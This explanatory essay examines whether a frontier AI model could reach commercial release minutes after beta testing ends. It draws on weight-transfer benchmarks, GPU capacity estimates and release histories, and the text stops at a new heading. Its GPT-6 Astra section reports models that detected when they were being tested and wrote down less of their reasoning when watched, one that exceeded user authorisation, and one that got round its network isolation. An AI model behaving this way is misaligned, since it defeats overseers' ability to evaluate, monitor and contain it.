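# Could an advanced AI model go from the end of beta testing to commercial release within minutes?

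## What does the claim say, and which interval does it measure?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop these models and sell access to them over the internet. Before a new model goes on sale, the developer's staff test it, and often there is also a beta test, in which selected outsiders use a nearly finished version to find faults. The time between the beta test and the release matters to customers and competitors. It also matters to governments, because any outside check on the finished model has to happen in that time.

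Some people infer that this time could shrink to minutes. The argument has no single author. In steps, it runs like this:

1. A finished AI model is software, a set of files.
2. Software copies at almost no cost.
3. A power plant or an aircraft does not copy. Somebody has to build each one.
4. So nothing physical holds up a finished model, and its first sale can follow its last test within minutes.

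The conclusion is about what could happen, so a developer waiting a month does not refute it unless the developer had to wait.

The comparison with physical plant is weaker than it looks, because builders finish an aircraft before its last test flight and a power plant before its final trials, so most of the construction falls outside the interval in question. Easy copying matters when many units are needed. An airline that wants fifty aircraft has to wait for the factory to build them, while a developer can copy one finished model fifty times.

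### One model's path to market

Larch is an invented model that serves as an example here. It consists of billions of numbers called weights, and training is a long computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. During training, the developer periodically saves the current weights as files, and each saved version is called a checkpoint. On 2 February the developer chooses the checkpoint that customers will eventually use, and Larch's weights don't change after that.

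To get an answer from a model, a computer has to load its weights and run it on a request, a step called inference. On 9 February, the developer's own programmers begin using Larch for their daily work. This is internal deployment. It can go on for months before a public release, and a release may never follow.

The beta test opens on 1 June and closes on 2 September. The model then gets sign-off, the formal decision by named people or bodies that it may move to the next stage, and the developer makes its first sale. The developer starts with a short list of buyers, so general availability, the stage at which any ordinary customer can use the model, comes two weeks after the first sale.

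| Date | What happens | Larch |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | The developer fixes the checkpoint it will sell | 2 February |
| First internal use | Staff start real work with the model | 9 February |
| Start of beta | Selected outsiders start looking for faults | 1 June |
| End of beta | They stop | 2 September, 10:00 |
| Sign-off | Named people approve the release | 2 September, 10:07 |
| First sale | A paying customer gets an answer | 2 September, 10:10 |
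| General availability | Any ordinary customer can use it | 16 September |

Real models may not follow this order. If beta testing reveals a fault that only more training can fix, the developer produces new weights, and the date in the first row then falls after testing began. The everyday terms for these dates are also ambiguous. "Finished" may mean that the model's weights are final, and "released" may refer to either of the last two rows.

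### The release gap

The release gap is the time from the end of the beta test to the first sale. Three pieces of work fill it, one after another. Somebody has to establish what the test results show, somebody has to decide on the strength of them, and engineers have to open the service. So:

release gap = time to assess results + time to decide + time to switch on

The interval runs from the end of beta testing to commercial release. It excludes work the developer did earlier, so it can be very short.

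Larch's gap is ten minutes. The reviewers had read the testers' reports every week all summer, so at 10:00 on the last day only that morning's reports remained, and they finished those in four minutes. The executives had agreed the day before on which findings would stop the release. None of those findings had come up, so they signed three minutes after the reviewers finished. The weights were already on running servers, and the engineers needed another three minutes to give customers access.

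Yet seven months, or 212 days, had passed since the final weights, and the release gap took up about one thirty-thousandth of that time. The gap measures how long the developer waits after the test, not how much testing came before. Outsiders had examined Larch for three months, but another developer could run a beta for a single afternoon and also start selling the model ten minutes later.

Suppose instead that the reviewers start reading the reports only when the beta closes and need six days to finish, and the executives, who have agreed on nothing beforehand, take two more days to agree. Switching the model on still takes three minutes, so the gap is now eight days and three minutes. Even if copying and loading the weights took no time, the developer would save at most those three minutes.

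The argument for release within minutes is incomplete. Software is easy to copy, which can shorten the time needed to switch the model on, though that time also depends on the size of the files and what hardware is ready. Easy copying doesn't shorten the time people need to assess results or decide. The argument must also assume that assessing and deciding take minutes too, or that the developer can do nearly all of both before the beta closes. Most of the disagreement worth having is about that assumption.

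### When does a beta end?

The sum is only as good as the dates that go into it, and the end of the beta is the slipperiest of them.

If the developer regards the beta as open until the executives have signed, assessing and deciding both happen during the beta, and the gap before release covers only switching the model on. The gap for the slow version of Larch then falls from eight days and three minutes to three minutes, though nobody has worked any faster. On this usage, the claim that a model can go on sale within minutes of the end of its beta is nearly true by definition and carries almost no information about the developer's conduct. Defining the end of the beta as the moment when the last tester stops looking for faults avoids this problem.

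A developer can also sell the beta itself as a preview. If Larch's testers pay from 1 June, the first sale comes 93 days before the beta ends, so the release gap is minus 93 days. A negative gap means that customers were paying while the developer was still looking for faults, not that the release was extraordinarily fast. The gap no longer equals the total time spent assessing, deciding and switching on, which cannot be negative. The developer did all three before 1 June, using evidence from earlier tests. For a paid preview, the interval to measure therefore runs from the last of those tests to the first paying tester.

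### Fast software and slow hardware

Rodney Brooks, an Australian roboticist and former director of the MIT Artificial Intelligence Lab, drew the contrast between software and physical plant before today's models existed, in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He wrote that platforms like Facebook released new features almost hourly, once the features had passed integration tests (checks that new code works with the rest of the system). He explained that deploying new code costs almost nothing and that, for many features, the company loses little if it has to roll back a faulty version.

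Brooks reported more care with the parts that earn money, such as the placement of advertisements, with changes perhaps only every few weeks. This slower pace matters more here than the hourly updates. Advertising code is no harder to copy than the code for a menu, but it changes less often because mistakes in it are expensive.

His examples of slow hardware include the B-52H bomber, which the US Air Force introduced in 1961 and still flew in 2017, and 2017 cars, many of which he expected to see on the road in 2040. But some of his slow cases are software, so being software is evidently not enough to make a product change quickly. He had seen factory computers running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, and one large maker of industrial controllers told him that it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. Facebook could update hourly because it ran its own servers and could undo a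 mistake, advantages that a factory owner whose production line stops doesn't have.

Continuous deployment is the fast extreme, in which every change that passes the automated tests goes into service without a separate decision. Such software routinely goes from its last test into use within minutes. The practice is used mainly for services that run in data centres, and frontier models mostly reach customers as such services, so the precedent is fair up to a point. But many teams do not achieve continuous deployment in practice, according to the software engineering book that Abseil, an open-source code project, hosts online. The book's case for frequent releases also depends on each release containing so few changes that engineers can easily trace a fault. A new frontier model is a very large change, because any of its billions of weights may differ from those of the previous model, and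 no engineer can read through the differences.

Nine years later, in August 2026, Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* separated the time that research takes from the time that hype, mass deployment and economic change take. Brooks still holds that extra copies of software cost nothing to make. He writes that a program can go from one machine to thousands with little need for supply chains or raw materials "if the machines already exist". That condition amends the second step of the argument for release within minutes, because copying the files does not supply the computers needed to run them.

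Most of Brooks's remarks on deployment concern what happens after the sale. He estimates that software typically takes twenty years or more to scale up, because some businesses wait to see how others fare and others do not want to change the way they work. His example is the operating system Unix. Bell Labs began it in 1969, and commercial versions were shipping fifteen years later. Linux, a free system of the same type, dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He says that reshaping an economy takes over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale. When a reader suggested that generative AI might shorten the cycle to perhaps ten years, Brooks replied that there was "no reason to assume that this time is different".

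Brooks supports these figures with cases he chose himself, and some of them mix different kinds of delay. In a shorter post, *Deployment at scale takes decades*, he traces a robot map-making method from a paper he published in 1985 to practical use about thirty years later, but researchers spent much of that time getting the method to work at all. The twenty-year figure is best taken as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb.

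### On sale and in use

Even if Brooks is right that adoption takes decades, Larch can still go from the end of beta testing to release in ten minutes. The release gap ends with availability, when customers can buy and use the model. Adoption comes afterwards, as people start using it and change their work around it, and happens at its own pace. The two are easy to confuse. The online magazine Inverse, in its summary of Brooks's 2017 essay, granted that it "may seem logical" for AI software to go live straight away, but objected that everyday use could take years, which is compatible with an immediate release.

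*When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, a 2023 essay, makes similar distinctions for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. It lists ten conditions such a system would have to meet, listing adoption separately from cost, reliability and an adequate chip supply. It estimates that the whole process would take years, probably decades.

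Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, distinguish between releasing software and people using it. They write that "adoption is about software use, not availability", in a passage that their critic oliviahelens quotes in *AI is Not Normal Technology*. A company can release a free product online to everyone in an instant, but people will still need time to change their habits and learn what can go wrong. In remarks reported by the publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan said that about a year after the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem in steps before they answer), fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used one on a given day. He attributed the figures to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Because they count daily use, they mostly miss people who needed such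 a model only once a week, but they show how far use can trail behind availability.

ChatGPT, however, reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix, according to Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment*. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that such comparisons leave out how many hours people spend with a product, and that a chatbot costs far less to try than a personal computer once did. In any case, user counts and Brooks's decades measure different things, because a hospital needs much longer to rebuild its procedures than a person needs to try a chatbot.

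*The real AI deploys itself* (2025), by the AI researcher David Scott Krueger, is the most direct challenge to the slow view. Krueger accepts that friction will hold back current AI for the foreseeable future, because businesses have to learn how to integrate it, managers don't trust it, and regulators stand in the way. But he argues that skilled people can already reduce much of this friction and are just scarce, and that AI at the level of the best human experts would end the scarcity. Its developer could send every firm a free AI consultant with a plan for integrating the system, offer a month's trial, and use AI salespeople and lobbyists to persuade anyone who still hesitated. Once some firms had adopted it, their competitors would feel strong pressure to follow. Krueger allows that mistrust and regulation might still slow adoption, though not by default.

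Krueger's argument depends on why adoption is slow. If the cause is a shortage of expertise, a supply of cheap expertise should speed adoption up, and the history of Unix is a poor guide. If a hospital board or a regulator has reasons to say no, more salesmanship may not help. Krueger is confident that it would, but he is assuming that the system would be persuasive enough. A short release gap matters less if wide use takes decades, because faults then have a long time to surface while few people depend on the model. If Krueger is right, most of that time disappears and the gap matters more.

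The dispute doesn't apply to one common kind of release, in which a developer puts a new model behind an application people already use. Those users move to the new model without deciding to, so for them availability and adoption happen at the same moment. Some ChatGPT users protested when OpenAI replaced a model whose "personality" they had liked, and Narayanan called such changes a new kind of switching cost.

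## How quickly can a finished model be switched on, and what hardware does it need?

Larch's engineers needed only three minutes to give customers access, because running servers already held the weights. Somebody had to get the weights there first. Between the final weights and the first paying customer, engineers do roughly six jobs:

1. Compress and package the weights. Training often leaves each weight as a two-byte number, and engineers round it to one byte or half a byte so that the model takes less memory and runs faster. They also cut the model into pieces, since a large one doesn't fit on a single chip.
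2. Copy the files to every data centre that will serve the model.
3. Load the pieces into the memory of the chips that will run them. Most of these chips are GPUs, a type of processor that began in computer graphics.
4. Check the outputs, by sending requests to the loaded model and comparing its answers with earlier ones.
5. Point the public model name at the new version. A customer's program asks for a model by name, and a routing program looks up the name and passes the request to the right servers.
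6. Open billing, by adding a price and giving customers' accounts permission to use the model.

The developer can complete every step through the checks before anyone approves the release. A beta test more or less requires this, because outsiders can't try a model until it is running on servers. By the last day of the beta, the developer only has to change the settings for the name and billing.

If the developer compresses the weights after the beta, customers will get a slightly different model from the one that people tested, because rounding changes nearly every weight a little. It is safer to compress the weights first and give testers the compressed model. Copying speed matters mainly when a fault found in the beta forces the developer to train the model further, because engineers must then copy, load and check the new weights between the end of the beta and the release.

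### Copying a trillion weights

Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion weights, which engineers also call parameters. Suppose each takes one byte and the developer sends one copy over a link of 400 gigabits per second, a fast connection of the kind found inside data centres:

1 trillion weights × 1 byte = 1 terabyte = 8,000 gigabits

8,000 gigabits ÷ 400 gigabits per second = 20 seconds

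At half a byte per weight, the copy takes 10 seconds. Over a 10-gigabit line, it takes a little over 13 minutes. These are minimum times because they assume the link carries no other traffic and never slows down.

Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint Engine* is a free program that replaces a model's weights on servers while they run. According to its project page, updating Kimi K2 on thousands of GPUs takes about 20 seconds. The page's benchmarks stop at 256 GPUs, so they only partly support this figure. Updating one copy of the model on 16 GPUs took 14.4 seconds, and updating sixteen copies on 256 GPUs took 16.0 seconds, plus about a second to collect information on where each weight should go. Because the fifteen extra copies added less than two seconds, the figure for thousands of GPUs is plausible.

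*TENT* (2026), a paper on another way of moving data between GPUs, provides a partial check on the figures from that page. It reports tests with version 0.2.0 of Moonshot's program in which models with around a trillion weights were updated across hundreds of GPUs within tens of seconds. For one smaller model on eight GPUs, it reports 5.3 to 7.2 seconds, compared with Moonshot AI's 3.5 to 4.1. Moonshot's figures may slightly overstate the program's speed, or the two teams may have started and stopped timing at different points.

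Extra copies add so little time because the machines can pass the model's weights to one another. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a single GPU reading from another received 825 gigabytes per second, but when eight read from the same source at once, each received only about 104. They then arranged the machines in a chain, so that each one forwarded the weights to the next while still receiving them, and each copy transferred at close to the speed of the link.

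Other teams have since reported shorter times than Moonshot's. LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026), from the group behind the open-source serving software SGLang, compares several ways to update the weights of Kimi K2. Loading them from disk takes several minutes. The usual method, in which a few machines broadcast the weights to all the others, took 53 seconds, and sending each piece straight to the GPU that needs it took 7.2 seconds. *fabric-lib* (2025) reports 1.3 seconds to transfer the weights of models of that scale from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs.

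Moving data accounts for very little of the longer loading times. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a system that sends about 260 gigabytes of weights to 24 GPUs. Transferring the data alone would take around 0.7 seconds per receiving machine, but measured updates took 15 to 18 seconds because the software also has to gather the weights from the training machines, convert them to another layout and load them. Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion weights. Standard programs took 45 to 117 seconds to load it, although the connection could have carried each GPU's share in about 1.2 seconds. These programs handle the model as tens of thousands of separate objects, and the overhead on each object adds up. The team's own method arranges all the weights in one continuous block in advance, then copies the block from GPUs that already hold the model.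 The team measured this at 0.32 seconds on one type of Nvidia machine.

| Model | Method | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion weights (LMSYS) | Loading from disk | Several minutes |
| Kimi K2 (LMSYS) | Broadcast from a few machines | 53 s |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Broadcast to 256 GPUs | 16 s |
| Kimi K2 (LMSYS) | Each piece sent directly | 7.2 s |
| Models up to 1 trillion weights (*fabric-lib*) | Each piece sent directly to 128 GPUs | 1.3 s |
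| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 260 GB sent (*FlashNext-RL*) | One layer at a time to 24 GPUs | 15–18 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6 trillion weights (Zhu and colleagues) | Standard loading programs | 45–117 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Zhu and colleagues) | One block, from GPUs that already hold it | 0.32 s |

None of these times comes from a public release. Engineers built most of the systems for reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its weights according to the results. The servers that run the attempts need new weights after each round, and expensive GPUs sit idle until they arrive. The measurements cover machines on fast local networks and exclude transfers between distant data centres. Most start with the server software already running.

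A release is less demanding in one respect, because no GPUs sit idle while the developer copies the weights, which can be done overnight. If a late fix means engineers have to copy them between the end of beta testing and release, even the slowest method in the table takes minutes.

### Software for a new design

Replacing weights on a running server works when the new model has the same internal design as the old one. A new design needs new serving software, which takes far longer to write than the weights take to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, is a recent example. LMSYS (2026) published its support for the model on 27 July, the day the weights came out. By then it had written new low-level code for the GPUs, trained a small helper model that drafts text for Kimi K3 to verify, and completed a 12-hour training run as a demonstration. That is too much work for one morning,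 so LMSYS must have started well before the weights were public.

Checking the outputs matters most here, because correct weights still produce bad answers if the software misplaces them or rounds them incorrectly. Moonshot AI warns that it has tested its patch for one-byte weights on only two models, and that others may have compatibility problems. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer reduces this risk by using the same model definition in its serving and training software, so engineers can compare the two outputs exactly. Skipping such a comparison saves a little time, but the developer may then sell a model that behaves differently from the one it tested.

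### Changing the name

The model name that customers use is set separately from the weights. In a worked example from Moonshot AI, the operator starts a server under the public name "checkpoint-engine-demo" with dummy weights, then loads the real ones. A developer can do the reverse for a launch, loading the weights under a private name and attaching the public name on launch day.

The *Laguna* report is one of the few documents in which a developer describes this part of the work. A proxy receives customers' requests and passes them to the company's models. An orchestrator runs alongside it, assigns machines to models and "can stand up new model deployments in seconds". The report gives no measurement to support this and presumably assumes that machines are available, but seconds are believable for a change to a routing table. The same table lets the developer send a small share of requests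 to the new version first, or send everyone back to the old one.

Opening billing is no harder technically, though somebody must have settled the price.

### How fast do ordinary software teams move?

Most software companies don't put changes into service within minutes, even if the technical steps take only minutes. Google Cloud's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report, according to *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025). DORA measures change lead time, among other things, and defines it as the time from code commit (when a programmer submits a finished change) to successful deployment.

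*What are the 2025 benchmarks for the key DORA metrics?*, from the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises the survey answers. The lead time, from a programmer submitting a change to the change entering service, was under an hour for only 9.4% of teams, between a day and a week for 31.9%, and more than a week for 43.5%. The remaining 15% or so took between an hour and a day, so roughly one team in four gets a change into service within a day. 16.2% of teams deploy on demand, several times a day, and 23.9% deploy less than once a month.

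These teams mostly ship files far smaller than a terabyte, so copying can't explain a week's delay. Teams spend the time on review, testing, approval and waiting for the next scheduled release. Lead time starts at the commit, and teams usually run many of their tests after that, so the survey doesn't measure how long they wait after their last test. The answers are also the teams' own estimates. But the survey suggests that a company able to deploy in minutes will often take days, for reasons that have little to do with hardware.

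Many deployments need immediate repair, but haste isn't obviously the cause. Among teams surveyed, 39.5% said that more than 16% of their deployments needed such repair, and only 8.5% kept the figure below 2%. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership points out that the teams that deploy most often had significantly lower failure rates than those that deploy monthly. Good teams may both deploy more often and fail less, and their small, frequent changes are a poor guide to the launch of a new frontier model.

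### How many GPUs does a launch need?

So far, the servers have already been in place. Brooks included that condition in his remark about copying software, and it is a problem for the idea that AI needs no physical plant.

Serving the first paying customer takes very little hardware. Zhu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on four GPUs, each holding 217 gigabytes of the model. A developer with four suitable GPUs to spare could serve one paying customer with a model of that size, which would end the gap between beta testing and commercial release.

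Serving the public takes more. Suppose customers send 100 million requests a day and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply to each. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Suppose also that each GPU can produce 1,000 tokens a second for all its users together:

100 million requests × 1,000 tokens = 100 billion tokens a day

100 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 seconds = about 1.16 million tokens a second

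1.16 million ÷ 1,000 tokens a second per GPU = about 1,160 GPUs

That figure is an average over a day. If traffic in the busiest hour is twice the average, the developer needs about 2,320 GPUs or has to make some customers wait.

The least reliable number in the calculation is 1,000 tokens a second. LMSYS reports 2,808 per GPU for Kimi K3. At that rate, about 410 GPUs would handle the average load. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's stock of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, 3.4 million at the end of 2025, could produce if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a later model in the Kimi series. The answer depends heavily on how much text the model has to read before it replies. Dividing Epoch's totals by the number of chips gives the rates below.

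| Text read per request | Tokens written per second per GPU | GPUs for the example load |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 5,880 | 200 |
| 25,000 tokens | 1,760 | 660 |
| 128,000 tokens | 147 | 7,900 |

Customers get the same amount of text in each row, but the last row needs about forty times as many GPUs as the first.

To write one token for every user, a group of chips must read the model's weights from memory, about 500 gigabytes for Kimi K2.6 at half a byte per weight. One reading serves all the users at once, so adding users reduces the amount of weight data read per token. But the chips must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, about 265 megabytes in the short case, and do arithmetic on it. This work grows with the length of the conversation and can't be shared between users. With 8,000 tokens of input, a rack of 72 GPUs keeps gaining from extra users until it has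 about 870. With 25,000 tokens, the gain stops at about 130 users.

Epoch AI uses the longer inputs to represent AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing software over many steps. A developer launching a model mainly for coding should plan nearer the bottom of the table. After checking its theory against 111 runs on real machines, Epoch cut its estimate for a rack from about 640,000 tokens a second to 400,000. It guesses that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so these figures may understate the hardware a frontier model needs.

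Even 7,900 GPUs are a small part of 3.4 million. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes using 128 GPUs to serve a trillion-weight model. A large developer owns or rents many times more machines than the example load needs, but those machines are usually busy.

### When the new model takes over the old one's machines

The easiest launch is one where the new model replaces an older one, because the developer doesn't have to buy more GPUs. Suppose an older model serves the example load on 1,160 GPUs, and Larch is the same size and equally fast. Engineers take 116 GPUs away from the old model, load Larch onto them, send it a tenth of the requests, and repeat until all the GPUs run Larch. If each round of loading takes two minutes, the ten rounds take 20 minutes, not counting checks. The developer needs only enough spare capacity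 to run on nine-tenths of its GPUs for a few minutes at a time.

The swap stops working if Larch needs twice as much computing per token, because the old model's 1,160 GPUs could then handle only half the load. Larch might also produce more tokens. If it reasons at length before it answers, it might produce 3,000 tokens where the old model produced 1,000, and the developer would need three times the hardware to serve the same number of customers. Some customers may have built products around the old model and want to keep it, so the developer would have to run both models, at least for a while. Keeping an old version loaded in case the new one fails also takes hardware.

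Demand can also outgrow the hardware that a new model takes over from an old one. Use of OpenAI's API, the service through which businesses connect their own software to its models, rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*. Replacing one model with another of equal size adds no capacity for that growth. If the launch itself attracts new customers, they arrive while engineers are reassigning machines.

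### Launches that ran short of machines

OpenAI had this problem when it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025. At first, only subscribers to its most expensive plan, at $200 a month, could use the model in ChatGPT. Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had wanted to include the cheaper Plus plan from the start but had run out of GPUs, and that it would add tens of thousands the following week. The shortage delayed access for Plus subscribers, but it did not lengthen the release gap because the model was already on sale.

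In 2026 OpenAI decided to close Sora, its video-generation app, partly to free computing power for coding and business products based on a new model code-named Spud. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and September for the API. This shows a developer finding hardware for a new model by taking it from another product, which requires a decision months ahead, though it isn't an example of a delayed launch. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said she spent a lot of time looking for computing power at the last minute, and that the company was giving up projects because it didn't have enough.

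Anthropic tightened usage limits for existing customers at peak hours that spring. Its API was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to 8 April, according to The Decoder's account of the Journal's report, compared with the 99.99% usual among established cloud companies. That is nearly 23 hours of downtime instead of 13 minutes. The percentage doesn't separate the many causes of outages, but a service with so little spare capacity would struggle to absorb a popular launch. GitHub, which offers several developers' models through its coding assistant Copilot, introduced new limits on 10 April, citing rapid growth and intensive use.

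A developer can rent extra machines for launch week, but this was getting harder. The hourly price of renting one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips rose from $2.75 to $4.08 in two months. CoreWeave, a large company that rents out GPUs, raised its prices by more than 20% in late 2025 and began asking smaller customers to sign three-year contracts instead of one-year contracts.

Epoch AI expects the shortage of computing capacity to continue. Its proxies for demand grow about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can produce grows 3.4-fold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain, partly because nobody outside the companies knows how large the models behind the demand are. Efficiency is also improving quickly, so everyday users might move to smaller models that do the same work, leaving the large ones to customers who will pay more. A new frontier model would then be expensive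 or limited to a few buyers at first, but neither would lengthen the time between the end of testing and commercial release.

New computing capacity has to be built, and as with an aircraft, that work comes before the last test. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, an interview with the AI policy expert Lennart Heim, reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026), Vlad Galabov of the research firm Omdia lists electric power, grid connections, memory and chip manufacturing among the bottlenecks. A model on sale needs a power plant's output for as long as customers use it, even though the argument for release within minutes contrasts AI with power plants.

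## How long have frontier models taken from testing to release?

All seven dates are known for Larch because it is an invented example. Developers of real models announce the day a model goes on sale and sometimes mention when training ended. They rarely say when the last outside tester stopped or when executives approved the release, so the start of the release gap is usually unknown. Outsiders can still measure longer intervals that contain the gap, such as the time from the end of training to the first sale. If that interval was 100 days, the gap was at most 100 days but could have been only ten minutes.

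### GPT-2, GPT-4 and o3

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, on 14 February 2019, but published only a small version with about a twelfth as many weights as the largest. It explained in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* that people might misuse the full model, for instance to generate misleading news articles. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model on 5 November, 264 days after the announcement. The files were free, so this was not a commercial release. OpenAI could have published them all in February, but it used the time to watch what people did with the smaller versions, and reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

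GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test the model that same month and released it commercially on 14 March 2023, between six and seven and a half months after training ended. The report describes further training between an early version and the launch version to make the model more helpful and less likely to assist with harm, so the final weights date from some time after August. On launch day, Microsoft confirmed that its Bing search engine had been running on GPT-4 in a limited preview that opened on 7 February, so some of the public had used the model for five weeks before OpenAI sold it under its own name.

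OpenAI previewed o3, a reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 and invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access. It released o3 on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. But ARC Prize, whose reasoning test the December version had done well on, said OpenAI had confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, so OpenAI did not hold a finished o3 for all 117 days.

### From months of testing to days

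Shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that the company's staff and outside testers had recently been given only days to evaluate its newest models, compared with several months in the past. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4, while some of o3's testers had less than a week. One GPT-4 tester said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing.

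OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Because OpenAI explained the shorter times without denying them, the report is more credible than it would be with anonymous sources alone. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, also wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time. Automation addresses only part of the complaint, because a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but the GPT-4 tester was talking about capabilities that nobody had known to look for.

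o3 was public knowledge for 117 days before its release, but some safety testers had fewer than seven days to check it. The Financial Times also reported that safety tests often used earlier checkpoints instead of the version that customers received. OpenAI said the two were basically identical. A developer that tests earlier checkpoints can finish its safety tests before the final weights exist, in which case the time from the last test to commercial release includes some training.

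### Claude Mythos

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rough timeline for Claude Mythos in a post on X. He said that Anthropic first had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 and did not make them generally available until June, when stronger cybersecurity safeguards were ready (reported in Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*).

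Anthropic announced a limited preview of Claude Mythos on 7 April, with no plans for a public release, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026). The model could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write programs to exploit them. Roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, received access through Project Glasswing, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* They were to find and repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's system card for its June models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which describes the models and their tests, is dated 9 June.

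Amodei gave only the month, so the wait can only be estimated as 38 to 65 days until the preview and 101 to 128 days until the June system card. The date of the first sale is less certain. Anthropic gave the partners $100 million in credits, so they may have been using the model for weeks before any of them paid for it. The preview was also unusual as a beta test because the partners were mainly testing their own software rather than the model.

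Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Mythos* that the model was the first since GPT-2 that a developer had initially kept from the public altogether. He accepted Anthropic's reason, partly because the world's largest technology and security firms were cooperating and a bluff would have backfired. R&D World suspected that a shortage of computing power had also played a part, noting that Anthropic had stopped its subscriptions from working with outside agent programs three days before the announcement. Big Technology asked whether the talk of danger was marketing or a cover story for the same shortage.

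These motives are compatible, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the delay each one caused. Amodei gave his account in reply to a critic, and he had an interest in making the delay sound like a large sacrifice. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The preview and the June release were public, so only the February date depends on his account.

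### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for deciding which safeguards a model needs. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. OpenAI also said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model before deployment.

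OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, Astra became OpenAI's first model rated Critical in cybersecurity. AFP reported that the rollout began with selected customers on 3 September. ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days.

The first customers therefore received Astra 27 days after the warning and two days after the designation. The two days don't measure the time from the end of testing to release. Deciding how dangerous a model is and approving its sale are separate decisions, and the testers may have stopped well before 1 September or continued after it.

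Some questions about the model remained after the extra weeks. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Rodriguez says the testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a second-hand summary from a podcast, and the testers' actual finding may have been more qualified.

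Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI had by then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model got round its network isolation. That pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026).

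In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several scientists welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford added that outsiders need a way to find out how a company reaches such a decision. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. By late November, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, which Mowshowitz mentions in *AI #196*. Astra 6.2 may be a different model, but if it is a repaired GPT-6.1, the repair took about two months at most.

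The GPT-6.1 case also shows that the argument for release within minutes depends on what testers find. Larch's executives could sign so quickly because the testers had found none of the problems listed as reasons to stop the release. When testers do find one, the developer has to repair the model and test it again, or give it up, however fast its engineers can open the service.

### The models Anthropic kept

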